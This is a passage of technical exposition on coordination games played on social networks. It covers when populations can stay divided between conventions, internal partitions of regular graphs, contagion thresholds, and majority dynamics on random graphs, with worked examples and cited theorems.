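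At weights above 1, the extra agent prefers matching the host to having the better action, so the split is no longer an equilibrium and only all-A and all-B remain. On this network, a divided population is possible only for weights from 1/3 to 1, so a heavier weight does not always allow more diversity.

The reason is that the extra agent is herself a group of one that keeps to A, and groups on A face the opposite condition, x − y ≥ −Δ/τ, where x and y again count neighbours inside and outside the group. Members of a group on A can have up to Δ/τ more neighbours outside than inside and still prefer A, but this margin shrinks as τ rises. The thresholds for groups on B and on A both approach zero as τ grows, so when τ is very large each agent follows the majority of her neighbours and A's material advantage only breaks ties.

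### The theorem of Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil

Acemoglu and colleagues prove a related result, the first theorem in their paper, for a population whose material payoffs can change. They set the material gap to 1, start everyone on the same action and count only strong links as links. The theorem covers light and heavy weights:

- If τ ≤ 1/d_max, any two agents joined by a chain of strong links play the same action at all times.
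- If τ > 1/d_min, everyone goes on playing the action they started with.

Under the criterion, this does not seem to show that a wish to match one's neighbours produces agreement both when it is weak and when it is strong.

When τ is below 1/d_max, everyone has fewer than Δ/τ neighbours, so anyone who knows which action is materially better takes it whatever her neighbours do. Agents agree because they have the same preferences and information, and Acemoglu and colleagues point out that they would agree even if τ were zero. In their model, strong links let an agent see what her neighbours do and earn. As soon as two neighbours choose differently, both know which action is better, and the one with the worse action switches. Since agents in this model do not always know which action is better, the theorem guarantees only that linked agents will choose the same one. If everyone knew the payoffs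 from the start, as in the derivation above, they would all choose A.

The bound of 1/d_max is also stricter than agreement requires. In a connected network where both actions are in use, some agent on B has a neighbour on A. If she has d neighbours, at most d − 1 of them are on B, so her surplus is at most d − 2. With Δ = 1, no split can last when τ is below 1/(d_max − 2). Both networks built from cliques have d_max = 5, so this threshold is 1/3, and a split becomes possible in each at exactly that weight. In a row or ring, nobody has more than two neighbours, so no split can last at any weight. At weights between 1/d_max and 1/(d_max − 2), the agents agree, but they may agree on B.

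The appendix proof for light weights mistakenly uses the condition τ ≤ 1/d_min instead of the theorem's τ ≤ 1/d_max. The looser condition is not enough, because the clique with an extra agent satisfies it at τ = 2/5 (d_min is 1), yet the host and the extra agent keep playing different actions. The theorem as stated is not affected.

For heavy weights, the theorem follows from applying the criterion to the whole population. If τ > 1/d_min, every agent whose neighbours are all on B would lose more than 1 by leaving, so a population that starts on B stays there, and one that starts on A stays on A. Acemoglu and colleagues assume a unanimous start, so a high enough weight preserves coordination. Their statement that it allows coordination to be achieved is less accurate.

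On the cube, the outcome depends on this assumption. Each of the eight corners has three neighbours, so d_max and d_min are equal and the theorem covers every weight. If everyone starts on one action, the population never divides. But each corner has two neighbours on its own face and one on the opposite face, a surplus of 1, and Yero and colleagues give the faces of the cube as an example of defensive alliances with k = 1. If τ is at least 1 and the corners of one face start on B while the others start on A, both faces keep their starting actions.

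The result for heavy weights also depends on who responds first after a mistake. Agents in this model occasionally take the wrong action by accident, and in the proof an agent who has done so sees that all her neighbours are still on B and switches back. But suppose a neighbour reacts first, in a clique of five at τ = 0.3. That neighbour has one neighbour on A and three on B, so her payoff is 1.3 from A and 0.9 from B, and she switches to A. At weights of 1/2 or more, a single mistake can't spread this way, because three matches on B are then worth at least as much as one match on A plus the material gain.

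### Weights between the two bounds

The theorem does not cover weights between 1/d_max and 1/d_min. What happens there depends on the network, as the three examples show.

| Network, with Δ = 1 | 1/d_max | Critical weight | 1/d_min | Weights at which a split can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two five-agent cliques, one link | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 and above |
| Star with ten leaves | 1/10 | 1 | 1 | None, apart from ties at exactly 1 |
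| Five-agent clique with one extra agent | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 to 1 |

On the star, all-A is the only equilibrium throughout the range. On the clique with an extra agent, all-A is the only equilibrium for weights up to 1/3, and above that the clique can keep to B. The largest and smallest degrees are therefore not enough to predict the outcome, which also depends on how the agents with many neighbours are linked to each other.

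Acemoglu and colleagues give an example of a connected network at τ = 2/5 in which one half plays one action and the other half plays the other, and conclude that a high enough weight on matching can keep a connected society diverse. At this τ, the criterion requires every agent on the worse action to have a surplus of at least 3. An agent on that side with one neighbour across the border must therefore have four on her own side, so the side has at least five members. The two cliques joined by one link just meet this minimum.

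But if the two cliques started together on B, the theorem implies that everybody would stay there, since d_min is 4 and 2/5 is more than 1/4. The split is an equilibrium, so this population can stay divided if it starts that way, perhaps because the cliques formed separately and the link came later. The clique with an extra agent does divide from a common start on B at the same weight, because it has an agent with fewer than Δ/τ neighbours, who moves to A even if nobody else does. A population that starts on B therefore stays there unless it has such an agent, in which case the removal procedure shows how many others follow.

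### What a heavier weight protects

An agent who switches from B to A while everyone else stays at B loses τd − Δ, and this loss grows with the weight τ. If everyone switched together, each agent would gain Δ at any weight. Increasing τ therefore makes all-B harder to leave but no better relative to all-A.

The weight on matching keeps B stable only because agents move separately and consider only their neighbours' current actions. All-A gives every agent a payoff of Δ + τd, the highest she can get in any pattern, so a population that could agree jointly would choose it at any weight.

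Foresight would also be enough if each agent chose once, in a known order. If everyone before her had chosen A, the last agent would choose A. Knowing this, the agent before her would also choose A, since she would then get the highest payoff possible, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier agent, back to the first. Langtry and colleagues prove more general versions of both results for games in which everyone benefits when a neighbour takes the new action. The matching payoff does not meet this condition, because an agent on B loses when a neighbour moves to A, but both results still hold here because all-A is best for everybody.

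A heavier weight will not unite an already divided population, either, unless some agents are as weakly attached to their own side as the extra agent was. Suppose the two cliques are split at τ = 2/5 and the weight rises tenfold, to 4. The bridge agent on B now earns 16 by staying and would earn 5 by switching, so she has more reason to stay than before. Reducing the weight works better. For example, a gateway that passed some messages between the two programs would make a match less valuable. If this lowered τ to 0.3, the bridge agent on B would switch, the rest of her clique would follow, and everyone would be on A. They would stay on A if the gateway closed and the weight returned to 2/5.

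## Why a connected population can stay divided

The two cliques joined by one link could stay divided because each member of the clique on B had at least Δ/τ more neighbours inside the clique than outside it. If the two actions are almost equally good, Δ/τ is close to zero, so whether a population can stay divided depends only on the pattern of links.

If Δ is exactly zero, a split is an equilibrium when everyone has at least as many neighbours on their own side as on the other. If A is better by less than τ, people on A still need only a tie, but people on B need at least one more neighbour on B than on A, because the difference must be a whole number. In a row of people whose left half plays B and whose right half plays A, the last person on B has one neighbour on each action, so she has no reason to switch if the actions are equally good. If A is better by any amount, she switches, and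 the others on B follow one by one.

### Cohesive groups

Morris calls a group p-cohesive if every member has at least a share p of her neighbours inside it. If q is the threshold for preferring A, an agent is content with A when at least a share q of her neighbours play A, and with B when at least a share 1 − q play B. A split is therefore an equilibrium exactly when the group playing A is q-cohesive and the group playing B is (1 − q)-cohesive.

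On an infinite grid where everyone has four neighbours, a straight border leaves each person next to it with three neighbours on her own side and one across. Both sides are 3/4-cohesive, so the border holds for any q from 1/4 to 3/4. A finite enclave is more fragile because no finite group on the grid is more than 1/2-cohesive. The rightmost person in the group's top row has at most two of her four neighbours inside it. If A has any advantage, the people at the corners of a B enclave switch to A, which creates new corners, and this repeats until the enclave disappears.

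A split exists if the population contains two groups that don't overlap, one q-cohesive and the other (1 − q)-cohesive. Suppose the first group starts on A and everybody else on B, and anyone outside both groups switches to A once a share q of her neighbours play it. As with a single self-sustaining group, nobody who has switched wants to go back. Members of the second group always have enough neighbours on B to stay, so the switching ends in a split.

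Morris proves that an infinite network can stay split between conventions if it has low neighbour growth, meaning that the number of people within n steps of a given person grows more slowly than exponentially in n. The grid has low neighbour growth because this number is 2n² + 2n + 1. In a hierarchy where everyone has m subordinates, each step down multiplies the number by m, so growth is exponential and the condition fails.

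The result, his Proposition 5, uses the contagion threshold ξ, the highest q at which an action can spread from finitely many people to the whole infinite network. If neighbour growth is low, a split equilibrium exists for every q from ξ to 1 − ξ. This range always contains 1/2 because ξ is never more than 1/2. It follows (Corollary 4) that both actions can survive in equilibrium when neighbour growth is low and payoffs are exactly symmetric. On the grid ξ is 1/4, which gives the same range as the straight border. On an infinite line ξ is 1/2, so the range is the single point 1/2 and the split depends on exact ties.

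When q is at most 1/2, the first step of the proof is to find a finite 1/2-cohesive group. Among the people within n + 1 steps of some person, the outermost layer is marked first. Anyone with more than half of her neighbours marked is then marked too, and this step is repeated. Each new mark removes at least one link between marked and unmarked people. If nobody has more than M neighbours, the outer layer starts with at most M such links per member, so there can be at most M new marks per member of that layer. With low growth, the outer layer is a tiny fraction of the whole set for some n, so some people stay unmarked. At least half of each one's neighbours are also unmarked, so they form the finite group. Since q is at least ξ, the rest of the network contains an infinite (1 − q)-cohesive group, and these two groups are enough for both actions to persist. Swapping the actions covers the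 case where q is above 1/2.

Low neighbour growth is sufficient for a split but not necessary. A hierarchy can split without it. Cutting off a branch a few levels down breaks only the link between one person and her superior, so if each person has m subordinates, both sides are m/(m + 1)-cohesive.

Whether real networks meet the condition depends on which relationships count as links. Morris cites Stanley Milgram's estimate from the 1960s that each American had about 500 acquaintances. If none of these overlapped, 125 million of the 200 million Americans would have been within three steps of any one person. If the population stood in a circle and each person knew only the 250 people on either side, the median distance would have been 200,000 steps. Milgram found a median of five, much nearer the first case. But Morris also cites a study of schoolchildren in which the number of people reached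 grew far more slowly through best friends than through seventh- and eighth-best friends. The theorem therefore seems more relevant to habits people share with close friends than with acquaintances.

### Finite networks

In a finite network with q = 1/2, a split is an equilibrium if everyone has at least half of her neighbours on her own side. Graph theorists call such a split an internal, friendly, satisfactory or assortative partition.

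A complete network, where everyone is connected to everyone else, has no stable division. If ten people split five and five, each has four neighbours on her own side and five on the other, so she would match more neighbours by switching. In an uneven split, people on the smaller side have even fewer matching neighbours.

Three buyers who each deal with the same three sellers cannot stay divided either, although no two buyers are neighbours. Each person has three neighbours and needs at least two of them to choose the same action as she does. A buyer who chooses A needs two sellers on A, and a buyer who chooses B needs two on B, but there are only three sellers. All the buyers must therefore choose the same action, and the sellers then choose it too.

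The mathematician Matt DeVos asked whether, for any fixed number r, all but finitely many networks in which everyone has r neighbours have an internal partition. Lin and Zeng (2026) prove this for r = 5 and r = 8 in *Internal partitions of 5-regular and 8-regular graphs*, and summarise the earlier results.

| Neighbours per agent | Networks known to have an internal partition |
|---|---|
| 3 | All except the complete network of four and the three buyers and sellers |
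| 4 | All except the complete network of five |
| 5 | All with at least 10 million agents |
| 6 | All with at least 12 agents |
| 8 | All with at least 10 million agents |

Lin and Zeng divide the population into equal halves with as few links as possible between them. They show that each half contains a group whose members all have at least half of their neighbours in the group. The two groups don't overlap, so Morris's argument turns them into a split, though not necessarily an equal one. Lin and Zeng do not claim that 10 million is the smallest number that works.

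For other values of r, the known results concern typical networks. *Asymptotically Almost Every 2r-regular Graph has an Internal Partition* (Linial and Louis, 2017) showed that for any even number of neighbours, the proportion of networks with an internal partition tends to 1 as the population grows. *Bisection width, max-cut and internal partitions of 5-regular graphs* (Csóka, Fekete and colleagues, 2025) proved the same for five neighbours. Both results allow infinitely many exceptions.

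A theorem by Michael Stiebitz, which Lin and Zeng cite, implies that every network can be split in two so that each person is at most one neighbour short of having half her neighbours on her own side. Someone with ten neighbours, for example, has at least four on her own side, so she gains at most 2τ by switching. A switching cost of 2τ would therefore be enough to make some split stable in any network, even a complete one.

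Excluding some patterns of links also guarantees that a split exists. For example, Behrens, Arpino and colleagues (2022) mention in *(Dis)assortative Partitions on Random Regular Graphs* that an internal partition always exists if everyone has the same number of neighbours, at least three, and the network has no closed loops of four people. The complete networks and the buyer-seller networks both contain many of these loops.

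### How wide the margin can be

An internal partition may have no margin, in which case any gap in material payoff between the two conventions can upset it. For large random networks, mathematicians have worked out how far above half each member's share of same-side neighbours can be.

Suppose a fair coin decides whether each pair of n people is linked, so that everyone has about n/2 neighbours. Zoltán Füredi conjecture in 1988 that such a network can be divided into equal halves with nearly everyone having at least as many neighbours on her own side as across. Ferber, Kwan, Narayanan and colleagues (2021), in *Friendly bisections of random graphs*, proved this, with a number of exceptions that is a vanishing fraction of n. Minzer, Sah and Sawhney (2023), in *On Perfectly Friendly Bisections of Random Graphs*, then removed the exceptions and found the widest possible margin. For any ε > 0,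 with probability tending to 1 as n grows:

- there is an equal split in which everyone has at least (γ − ε)√n more neighbours on her own side than on the other, where γ is about 0.17566;
- there is no equal split in which everyone has at least (γ + ε)√n more.

The theorem depends on a numerical hypothesis about the maximum of an explicit function, which they checked by computer.

With 10,000 people, each person's matching neighbours outnumber the non-matching ones by about 17 out of 5,000. If τ is the payoff from matching one neighbour, the split would survive a material payoff gap of 17τ between the two actions. By comparison, a person whose neighbours all played the same action would lose 5,000τ by switching away from it.

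Behrens and colleagues studied large random networks in which everyone has the same small number of neighbours, d. They used non-rigorous methods from statistical physics to calculate the largest number of neighbours that everyone can have on their own side when the population is split equally.

| Neighbours (d) | On own side | On other side | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
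| 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 100 | 52 | 48 | 4 |
| 500 | 254 | 246 | 8 |

For large d, the number on one's own side approaches d/2 + 0.17566√d, with the same constant as in the theorem. If two cliques of 101 people are joined by one link, however, everyone has a surplus of at least 99. Random networks do allow division, but a small material advantage is enough to upset an even split. An uneven split can withstand a larger advantage. When everyone has four neighbours, a ring of people can stay on A among people on B, because each has two neighbours on A and two on B, and A's advantage breaks the tie. The outsiders stay on B for any gap up to 2τ if none of them has more than one neighbour in the ring.

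### Finding a split

The uniform equilibria are obvious, but a split equilibrium can be hard to find. Deciding whether an arbitrary network has an internal partition is NP-hard, so a method that is fast on all networks is unlikely to exist, as with finding the smallest self-sustaining group. *Faster exponential algorithms for cut problems via geometric data structures* (2025) gives the first method to improve on the 2ⁿ steps needed to try every split of n people. It takes about 1.9999977ⁿ steps, which is roughly a third as many for a million people.

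Splits are easier to find in typical networks. Behrens and colleagues ran two simple procedures on random networks with equal degrees, and both readily found splits in which everyone had at least half their neighbours in their own group. They conjecture that splits with a wider margin are hard to find even when they exist, because even the nearest other such split differs in the actions of a sizeable fraction of the population. Minzer and colleagues prove that any two splits close to the maximum margin are either nearly the same or very different, so a search that changes a few people at a time cannot move gradually through such splits from one to a very different one.

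The closest proof that robust divisions are hard to find concerns a model from physics in which links have random strengths and some reward a mismatch. *Strong Low Degree Hardness for Stable Local Optima in Spin Glasses* (Huang and Sellke, 2025) shows that, in this model, algorithms fail to find states that are stable by a margin if small changes to their input change their output only slightly. Alessandro Treves and Daniel Amit argued in 1988 that the most stable states should be the easiest to reach, but Behrens and colleagues argue the opposite. If Behrens and colleagues are right, people who adjust to their neighbours one at a time are unlikely to arrive at a robust division in a random network, so a robust division in a real population would suggest that its network has distinct communities.

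Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2023), in *Some coordination problems are harder than others*, consider two groups that each prefer their own language but also want to match their neighbours. A planner can quickly compute the pattern of language choices with the highest total payoff, but some people may want to deviate from it. Finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard.

### More than two actions, and one-way links

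With more than two actions, an agent needs at least as many neighbours on her own action as on any other, but this can be fewer than half of them. The three buyers and three sellers, who cannot divide between two actions, can therefore divide among three equally good ones. If each action has one buyer and one seller, everybody has one neighbour on each action and nothing to gain by switching. McAlister (2026), in *Structured Coordination Games on Planar Graphs*, describes such equilibria as local versions of the minimum cut, the division with the fewest links between parts. Any switch that benefits an agent reduces the number of links between agents on different actions. This number cannot fall forever, so beneficial switches made one at a time always end in an equilibrium.

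Rahn and Schäfer point out in *Efficient Equilibria in Polymatrix Coordination Games* that the same reasoning works if links have different strengths and people have private preferences. The equilibrium may be poor, however. In their example, each person can choose either a private action, available to no one else, or a common one. If everyone chooses their private action, nobody matches anyone and all payoffs are zero, but no one gains by switching alone. Two neighbours who switched together would both gain. A stricter test requires that no pair can gain in this way, but when links differ in strength, there may be no pattern that passes it.

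If links run one way, even an ordinary equilibrium may not exist. Apt, Simon and Wojtczak (2019), in *Coordination Games on Weighted Directed Graphs*, study such games when people also have different sets of actions. For example, suppose Ana gains from matching only Carl, Ben from matching only Ana, and Carl from matching only Ben. A match is worth 2, and each person's favourite program is worth 1 by itself.

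| | Can match | On this program | Favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Carl | X | Y |
| Ben | Ana | Y | Z |
| Carl | Ben | Z | X |

If Carl uses X, Ana matches him. Ben can't match her, so he uses his favourite, Z, and Carl moves to Z to match him. Ana then goes back to Y, Ben joins her, and Carl returns to X, which restarts the cycle. Whatever the three choose, at least one of them wants to switch. Apt and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium is NP-complete, even if all links are equally strong and nobody has a favourite.

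They also prove that an equilibrium always exists if there are only two actions. In the proof, everyone on B who prefers A switches first, one at a time, until nobody on B wants to. Then people on A who prefer B switch. Each departure makes A less attractive, so nobody on B comes to prefer A, and the process ends after at most two switches per person. In other orders, people may never settle. For example, if three people in a ring each copy the person before them and only one plays A, that action can travel round the ring forever.

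### Using equilibria to find communities

Jackson and Storms (2017), in *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks*, define communities by how people behave, whereas researchers usually look for groups with many links inside and few outside. They list every group that could adopt an action in equilibrium, meaning that each member has at least a share q of her neighbours in the group and everyone outside has less than q. Two people belong to the same community, or "atom", if they act alike in all of these equilibria. With two cliques of five joined by one link and q = 1/2, the atoms are the two cliques.

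The members of an atom need not be close-knit. Jackson and Storms construct a network in which four people form an atom although no two of them are neighbours or share a neighbour. They always act alike because their positions in the network are similar enough.

When people in a large random network adopt an action once a certain share of their neighbours do, atoms (groups whose members always act alike) lie within types of people if everyone has a large enough share of her links with her own type and a small enough share with each other type. The adoption threshold must fall between those two shares. If people instead adopt an action once a fixed number of neighbours do, the whole network becomes one atom when links are dense enough.

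They compared atoms with the communities that a standard method, the Louvain algorithm, found in the friendship network of an American high school. For thresholds very close to 1/2, every atom lay inside a single community, and two communities contained more than one atom. At 1/4, atoms crossed community boundaries, because a behaviour adopted that easily would spread out of any community.

In an Indian village, atoms for thresholds near 1/2 divided a caste along subcaste lines. One subcaste was grouped with the village's largest caste, while most of another formed its own atom. But when Jackson and Storms required equilibria to hold across a range of thresholds more than 0.05 wider, everyone in the main connected part of the village was in a single atom.

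Atoms can also help someone choose first adopters. In simulations, picking them atom by atom achieved about 80% of the best possible spread, compared with about 50% for a random choice.

Jackson and Storms then reversed the procedure and estimated the threshold from behaviour. They counted the people whose action a given threshold fails to predict and chose the threshold with the fewest such errors. For smoking among the 1,221 students at the high school, the results were:

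| Rule | Students predicted wrongly |
|---|---|
| Smoke if at least 55% of friends do | 438 (36%) |
| Smoke if at least two friends do | 486 (40%) |
| Everyone smokes | 600 (49%) |

The share of a student's friends who smoke predicts smoking better than the number who do, which fits the models that give everyone the same threshold share. A statistical test strongly favours the share, but it assumes that students' errors are independent, which is doubtful among friends. Estimating the threshold separately for each school year reduced the errors by 24 and gave thresholds of 58% and 54% for the two youngest years and 39% for the two oldest.

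Smokers may also choose other smokers as friends, which would produce a similar pattern without peer influence. Jackson and Storms acknowledge this and assume peer influence for illustration, so the 55% may not measure a real threshold. The atoms don't depend on that assumption, since calculating them requires only the network and a value of q.

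## How an action spreads without mistakes

Which equilibrium a population reaches depends partly on where it starts, so knowing the network's equilibria is not enough to predict the outcome. The simplest way to find it is to follow the population round by round, with everyone playing the best response to what her neighbours did in the previous round and nobody making mistakes. The population can start on B with a few agents playing A, or as a random mixture of the two actions, and the same network may behave quite differently in the two cases.

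### From a few adopters

Morris's contagion threshold is the highest q at which A can spread from finitely many agents to an entire infinite network. All agents have the same q, and ties go to A.

On an infinite line everyone has two neighbours. If q is at most 1/2, a person switches to A when one neighbour plays it. Suppose two adjacent people start on A. Each keeps the other on A, and in the first round the people on either side join them. After t rounds, 2t + 2 people play A, and everyone eventually does. If q is above 1/2, a person needs both neighbours on A. The people just outside the starting group never have more than one, so A can't spread outward. The contagion threshold of the line is therefore 1/2.

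On the square grid, where everyone has four neighbours, one neighbour on A is enough if q is at most 1/4, and A again spreads from two adjacent adopters. If q is above 1/4, a person needs at least two such neighbours. Any finite starting group fits inside a rectangle, and nobody outside the rectangle has more than one neighbour inside it, so nobody outside ever switches. The contagion threshold of the grid is therefore 1/4.

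This can be restated in terms of τ, the weight on matching. A person on the grid with one neighbour on A and three on B gets Δ + τ from A and 3τ from B, leaving B's material payoff out of both. A therefore spreads from a few adopters when Δ/τ is at least 2. When the ratio is at least 4, A needs no initial adopters, because people prefer it even when all four neighbours are on B. In the messaging example, where Δ and τ are both 1, the better program would never spread beyond its rectangle.

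Morris's other examples include a row of regions and a hierarchy. Each region has m people, and each person is linked to everyone else in their region and to one person in each adjacent region. If a whole region is on A, a person in the next region has one neighbour on A and m on B. In a hierarchy with m subordinates per person, someone whose superior has just adopted A also has one neighbour on A and m on B. In both networks the contagion threshold is 1/(m + 1), so larger regions and teams are harder for A to enter.

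| Network | Neighbours | Contagion threshold | Δ/τ needed for A to spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | 1/2 | Anything above 0 |
| Grid | 4 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Grid with diagonal neighbours | 8 | 3/8 | 2 |
| Grid, everyone within two steps each way | 24 | 5/12 | 4 |
| Regions of m people | m + 1 | 1/(m + 1) | m − 1 |
| Hierarchy with m subordinates | m + 1 | 1/(m + 1) | m − 1 |

Morris uses grids with wider neighbourhoods to warn against reading too much into the figure of 1/4. Adding the diagonal neighbours raises the threshold to 3/8, and it approaches 1/2 as neighbourhoods grow. In the count form of the network payoff, however, wider neighbourhoods make it harder for A to spread. If people interact with everyone within n steps in each direction, someone just ahead of a straight front has as many neighbours behind the front as beyond her own row, but the 2n neighbours in her row also still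 play B. The material gap has to make up for them, so Δ/τ must be at least 2n. The network's contagion threshold rises towards 1/2, but each agent's own threshold rises towards 1/2 faster.

### Blocking groups and numberings

One of Morris's two general ways of finding the contagion threshold is to look for groups that block A. If a group starts on B and each member has more than a share 1 − q of her neighbours inside it, no member ever switches. If such a group exists outside every finite set of agents, A cannot spread to everyone from any finite start. Conversely, if A stops short, each person who never switches has less than a share q of her neighbours on A, and so more than 1 − q among the others who never switch. These people form a blocking group. The contagion threshold is therefore the smallest p such that every group that leaves out only finitely many agents contains an infinite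 (1 − p)-cohesive group, in which each member has at least a share 1 − p of her neighbours. On the grid, the people above any horizontal line form a 3/4-cohesive group, and the line can always be drawn above the starting group, so the threshold is at most 1/4.

This argument assumes that adopters never go back to B, although best responders sometimes do. Morris proves that the threshold is the same when they can switch back, but the starting group may have to be larger.

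The second way is to number the agents in an order in which A might reach them. Suppose everyone after the first K has at least a share p of her neighbours among people with lower numbers. If q is at most p and the first K start on A, A can reach everyone else in turn. The contagion threshold is the largest p for which some numbering works. Suppose people on the grid are numbered by their distance from a central person. The 4n people who are n steps away form a diamond. The four at its tips have one neighbour closer to the centre, and the others have two. This numbering therefore gives p = 1/4, and the blocking groups show that no other numbering gives a higher p.

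Numbering also gives a short proof that no network has a contagion threshold above 1/2. If one did, its people could be numbered so that everyone after the first K had more than half of her neighbours before her. The number of links between the first K people and everybody else is finite, because each person has finitely many neighbours. Adding the next person to the first group removes her links to earlier people from this count and adds her links to later people. Since more of her links go to earlier people, the count falls by at least one. The same happens with each person after her, so the count would eventually drop below zero, which is impossible.

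An action cannot spread from a finite group to an infinite network if everyone needs more than half of her neighbours to take it first. People always need more than half of their neighbours to take the materially worse action, B, before they will, however many neighbours they have. A few agents can sometimes move a population from B to A, but never from A to B.

How close a network's contagion threshold comes to 1/2 depends largely on how fast its neighbourhoods grow. If A reaches many new people in each round, most of their neighbours have not adopted it either, so each new person sees few adopters. Morris proves that the threshold is at least 1/2 − δ under two conditions. The first is low neighbour growth, which also guaranteed divided equilibria in the previous section. The second is that, among people far from the starting group, the share of a person's neighbours who are closer to the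 group varies by at most δ. The hierarchy meets the second condition exactly, because everyone has one superior, but its neighbourhoods grow exponentially. The grid's neighbourhoods grow slowly, but the share is 1/4 at the tips of the diamond and 1/2 elsewhere.

Low growth is not necessary, though. Morris also considers people on a line who know everyone within r steps and belong to a hierarchy with m subordinates each. The hierarchy makes the number of people within reach grow exponentially, yet the contagion threshold is at least r/(2r + m + 1). With r = 50 and m = 2, this is 50/103, or about 0.49. A can therefore have a good chance of spreading from a few adopters even when a few links connect distant people, provided that most people's contacts are local and overlap.

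### Revising together or in turn

Two friends who use different messaging programs may each switch to the other's on the same evening and still be unable to exchange messages. If each keeps responding to what the other did last, they will swap forever. When Δ is less than 2τ, a single adopter of A on the line starts the same kind of alternation. In the first round, her two neighbours copy her, while she returns to B because both of them were on B. In the second round, she is back on A, her neighbours are back on B, and the people two steps away have adopted A. The disturbance widens every round, but each person within it keeps alternating, so the line needs two adjacent adopters to settle on A.

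Goles and Olivos proved that in a finite network simultaneous revision ends either at rest or in a two-round cycle. Benjamini, Chan and colleagues (2014), in *Convergence, unanimity and disagreement in majority dynamics on unimodular graphs*, adapt their proof to a class of infinite networks. The argument counts, over the whole population, the mismatches between each person's action and her neighbours' actions one round earlier. It assumes that the actions are equally good and treats a person as her own neighbour if she could otherwise face a tie.

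- Her action in round t + 1 is the best reply to what her neighbours do in round t. It therefore mismatches no more of those actions than her own action in round t − 1 does, and it mismatches fewer if the two differ.
- Add this up over everyone. Because links run both ways, the mismatches between actions in round t − 1 and neighbours' actions in round t are the same ones that the previous round's count contained.
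- The count therefore never rises, and it falls whenever somebody does something different from two rounds before. It cannot fall for ever, so from some round on everyone repeats what she did two rounds earlier.

The argument still holds when there is a material gap, which adds a term to the quantity. It fails when links are one-way, as in the previous section's copying ring of three people, which has a cycle of three rounds.

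Two-round cycles are fairly common in small networks. Buskens and Snijders (2015), in *Effects of Network Characteristics on Reaching the Payoff-Dominant Equilibrium in Coordination Games*, simulated 112,614 connected networks of 2 to 25 agents. When all agents revised at once, 9.4% of the starting patterns led to a two-round cycle, and none led to a longer one.

Real people seldom revise their choices at the same time, and if they revise one at a time, they always reach an equilibrium. Morris shows that the order of revision doesn't affect whether A can spread from a few adopters, as long as agents switch only to best responses and keep getting chances to do so. Order can still affect which equilibrium a population reaches from a mixed start. If the two friends think the programs equally good, whoever moves first adopts the other's program, and both then keep it.

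### Random starts on the grid

A few adopters can take over the grid only if Δ/τ is at least 2, but a random start removes this requirement. Lee and Valentinyi (2000) prove in *Noisy Contagion Without Mutation* that if each agent on the grid has some positive probability of starting on the risk-dominant action, a sufficiently large population almost surely ends up with everyone playing it. For the payoffs used here, any material advantage is therefore enough.

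Four people on A in a two-by-two square stay on A, since each has two of her four neighbours in the square and A's advantage breaks the tie. A large random mixture contains many such squares. A solid rectangle of people on A never grows by itself, because each person just outside its edge has only one neighbour inside. But if one of the squares touches the edge, the person next to both the square and the rectangle has two neighbours on A. She switches, then the person next to her does, and so on to the rectangle's corners.

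With an even starting mix, all four people in a given square start on A with probability 1/16. An edge 200 people long has room for 100 separate squares, and the probability that none of them is entirely on A is (15/16)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.16%. A rectangle this large is therefore very unlikely to stop growing, and a big enough population contains one somewhere. Both the rectangle and the population must be larger if fewer people start on A. If only a tenth do, a given square forms with probability 1/10,000, and edges must be tens of thousands of people long before growth is very unlikely to stop.

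The working paper *Interactive contagion* (Lee and Valentinyi, 1997) distinguishes interactive spread, in which adopters in different places help one another, from the autonomous spread of a single cluster. Morris defines a second contagion threshold for random starts to capture the difference. He infers from Lee and Valentinyi's result that this threshold is 1/2 on the grid, compared with 1/4 when the action starts with a few adopters.

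Random starts don't help in his row of regions, where both thresholds are 1/(m + 1). With three people per region, everyone in a pair of adjacent regions has three of her four neighbours inside the pair, so if all six start on B, they stay there as long as Δ/τ is below 2. From an even mix, all six people in a given pair start on B with probability 1/64, so a row of 1,000 regions should have about 16 such pairs. On the grid, by contrast, finite enclaves of B do not last.

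### Majority dynamics on random networks

If the two actions are equally good, a best responder chooses the action most of her neighbours take. When everyone does this at once and keeps her current action in a tie, mathematicians call the process majority dynamics. They have studied it mainly on random networks in which each pair of n agents is linked with the same probability p, so everyone has about pn neighbours. A fair coin decides each agent's first action.

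The coins nearly always leave one action slightly ahead, typically by about √n agents. Benjamini and colleagues argue heuristically that this lead then grows by a factor of about √(pn) in every round. Each agent polls pn others, which turns a small lead in the population into a larger bias in her own choice. With a million agents and 100 neighbours each, the normal approximation gives a factor of about 0.8 × √100 = 8 while the lead is small. A starting lead of 0.1% of the population grows to about 0.8% after one round, 6% after two and nearly 50% after three. After four rounds, almost everyone has chosen the leading action.

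This calculation wrongly assumes that actions are reshuffled among the agents in every round. After the first round, an agent's action depends on her links, and the same links carry her influence to others, so proofs have to deal with this dependence. *Fast Convergence to Unanimity in Dense Erdős–Rényi Graphs* (Tamir, 2022) avoids some of the difficulty by redrawing the network in each round, and shows that with about √n neighbours per agent, three rounds are then both necessary and sufficient for unanimity.

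Benjamini and colleagues proved that when links are fixed and agents have at least a constant multiple of √n neighbours, all agents hold the initial majority's action after four rounds with probability at least 0.4. They conjectured that this probability tends to 1. Fountoulakis, Kang and Makai (2019) proved the conjecture in *Resolution of a conjecture on majority dynamics*, showing that for any ε one can choose the multiple so that the probability is at least 1 − ε. Later work extended the result to sparser networks.

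- Chakraborti, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Majority dynamics on sparse random graphs*, needed only about n^(2/5) log n neighbours and six rounds.
- Kim and Tran (2022), in *A new density limit for unanimity in majority dynamics on random graphs*, lowered the number to about n^(1/3) (log n)^(2/3).
- Goel and Sah (2026), in another paper called *Majority dynamics on sparse random graphs*, proved that n^ε neighbours are enough for any fixed ε > 0. The probability of unanimity tends to 1, and the number of rounds is of order 1/ε. With n^(1/4) neighbours, for example, ten rounds suffice.

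Kim and Tran explain why progress came in steps. Once the lead is of order √(n/p), the network is connected well enough that the leading side wins no matter which agents are on it. If one can follow the random process for t rounds, the lead reaches √n × (pn)^(t/2), which is large enough when p is at least about n^(−t/(t+1)). Following one round therefore covers p down to about n^(−1/2), and following two covers p down to about n^(−2/3). Goel and Sah found a way to follow any fixed number of rounds by grouping agents by their full history of actions and tracking the number of links between each pair of groups.

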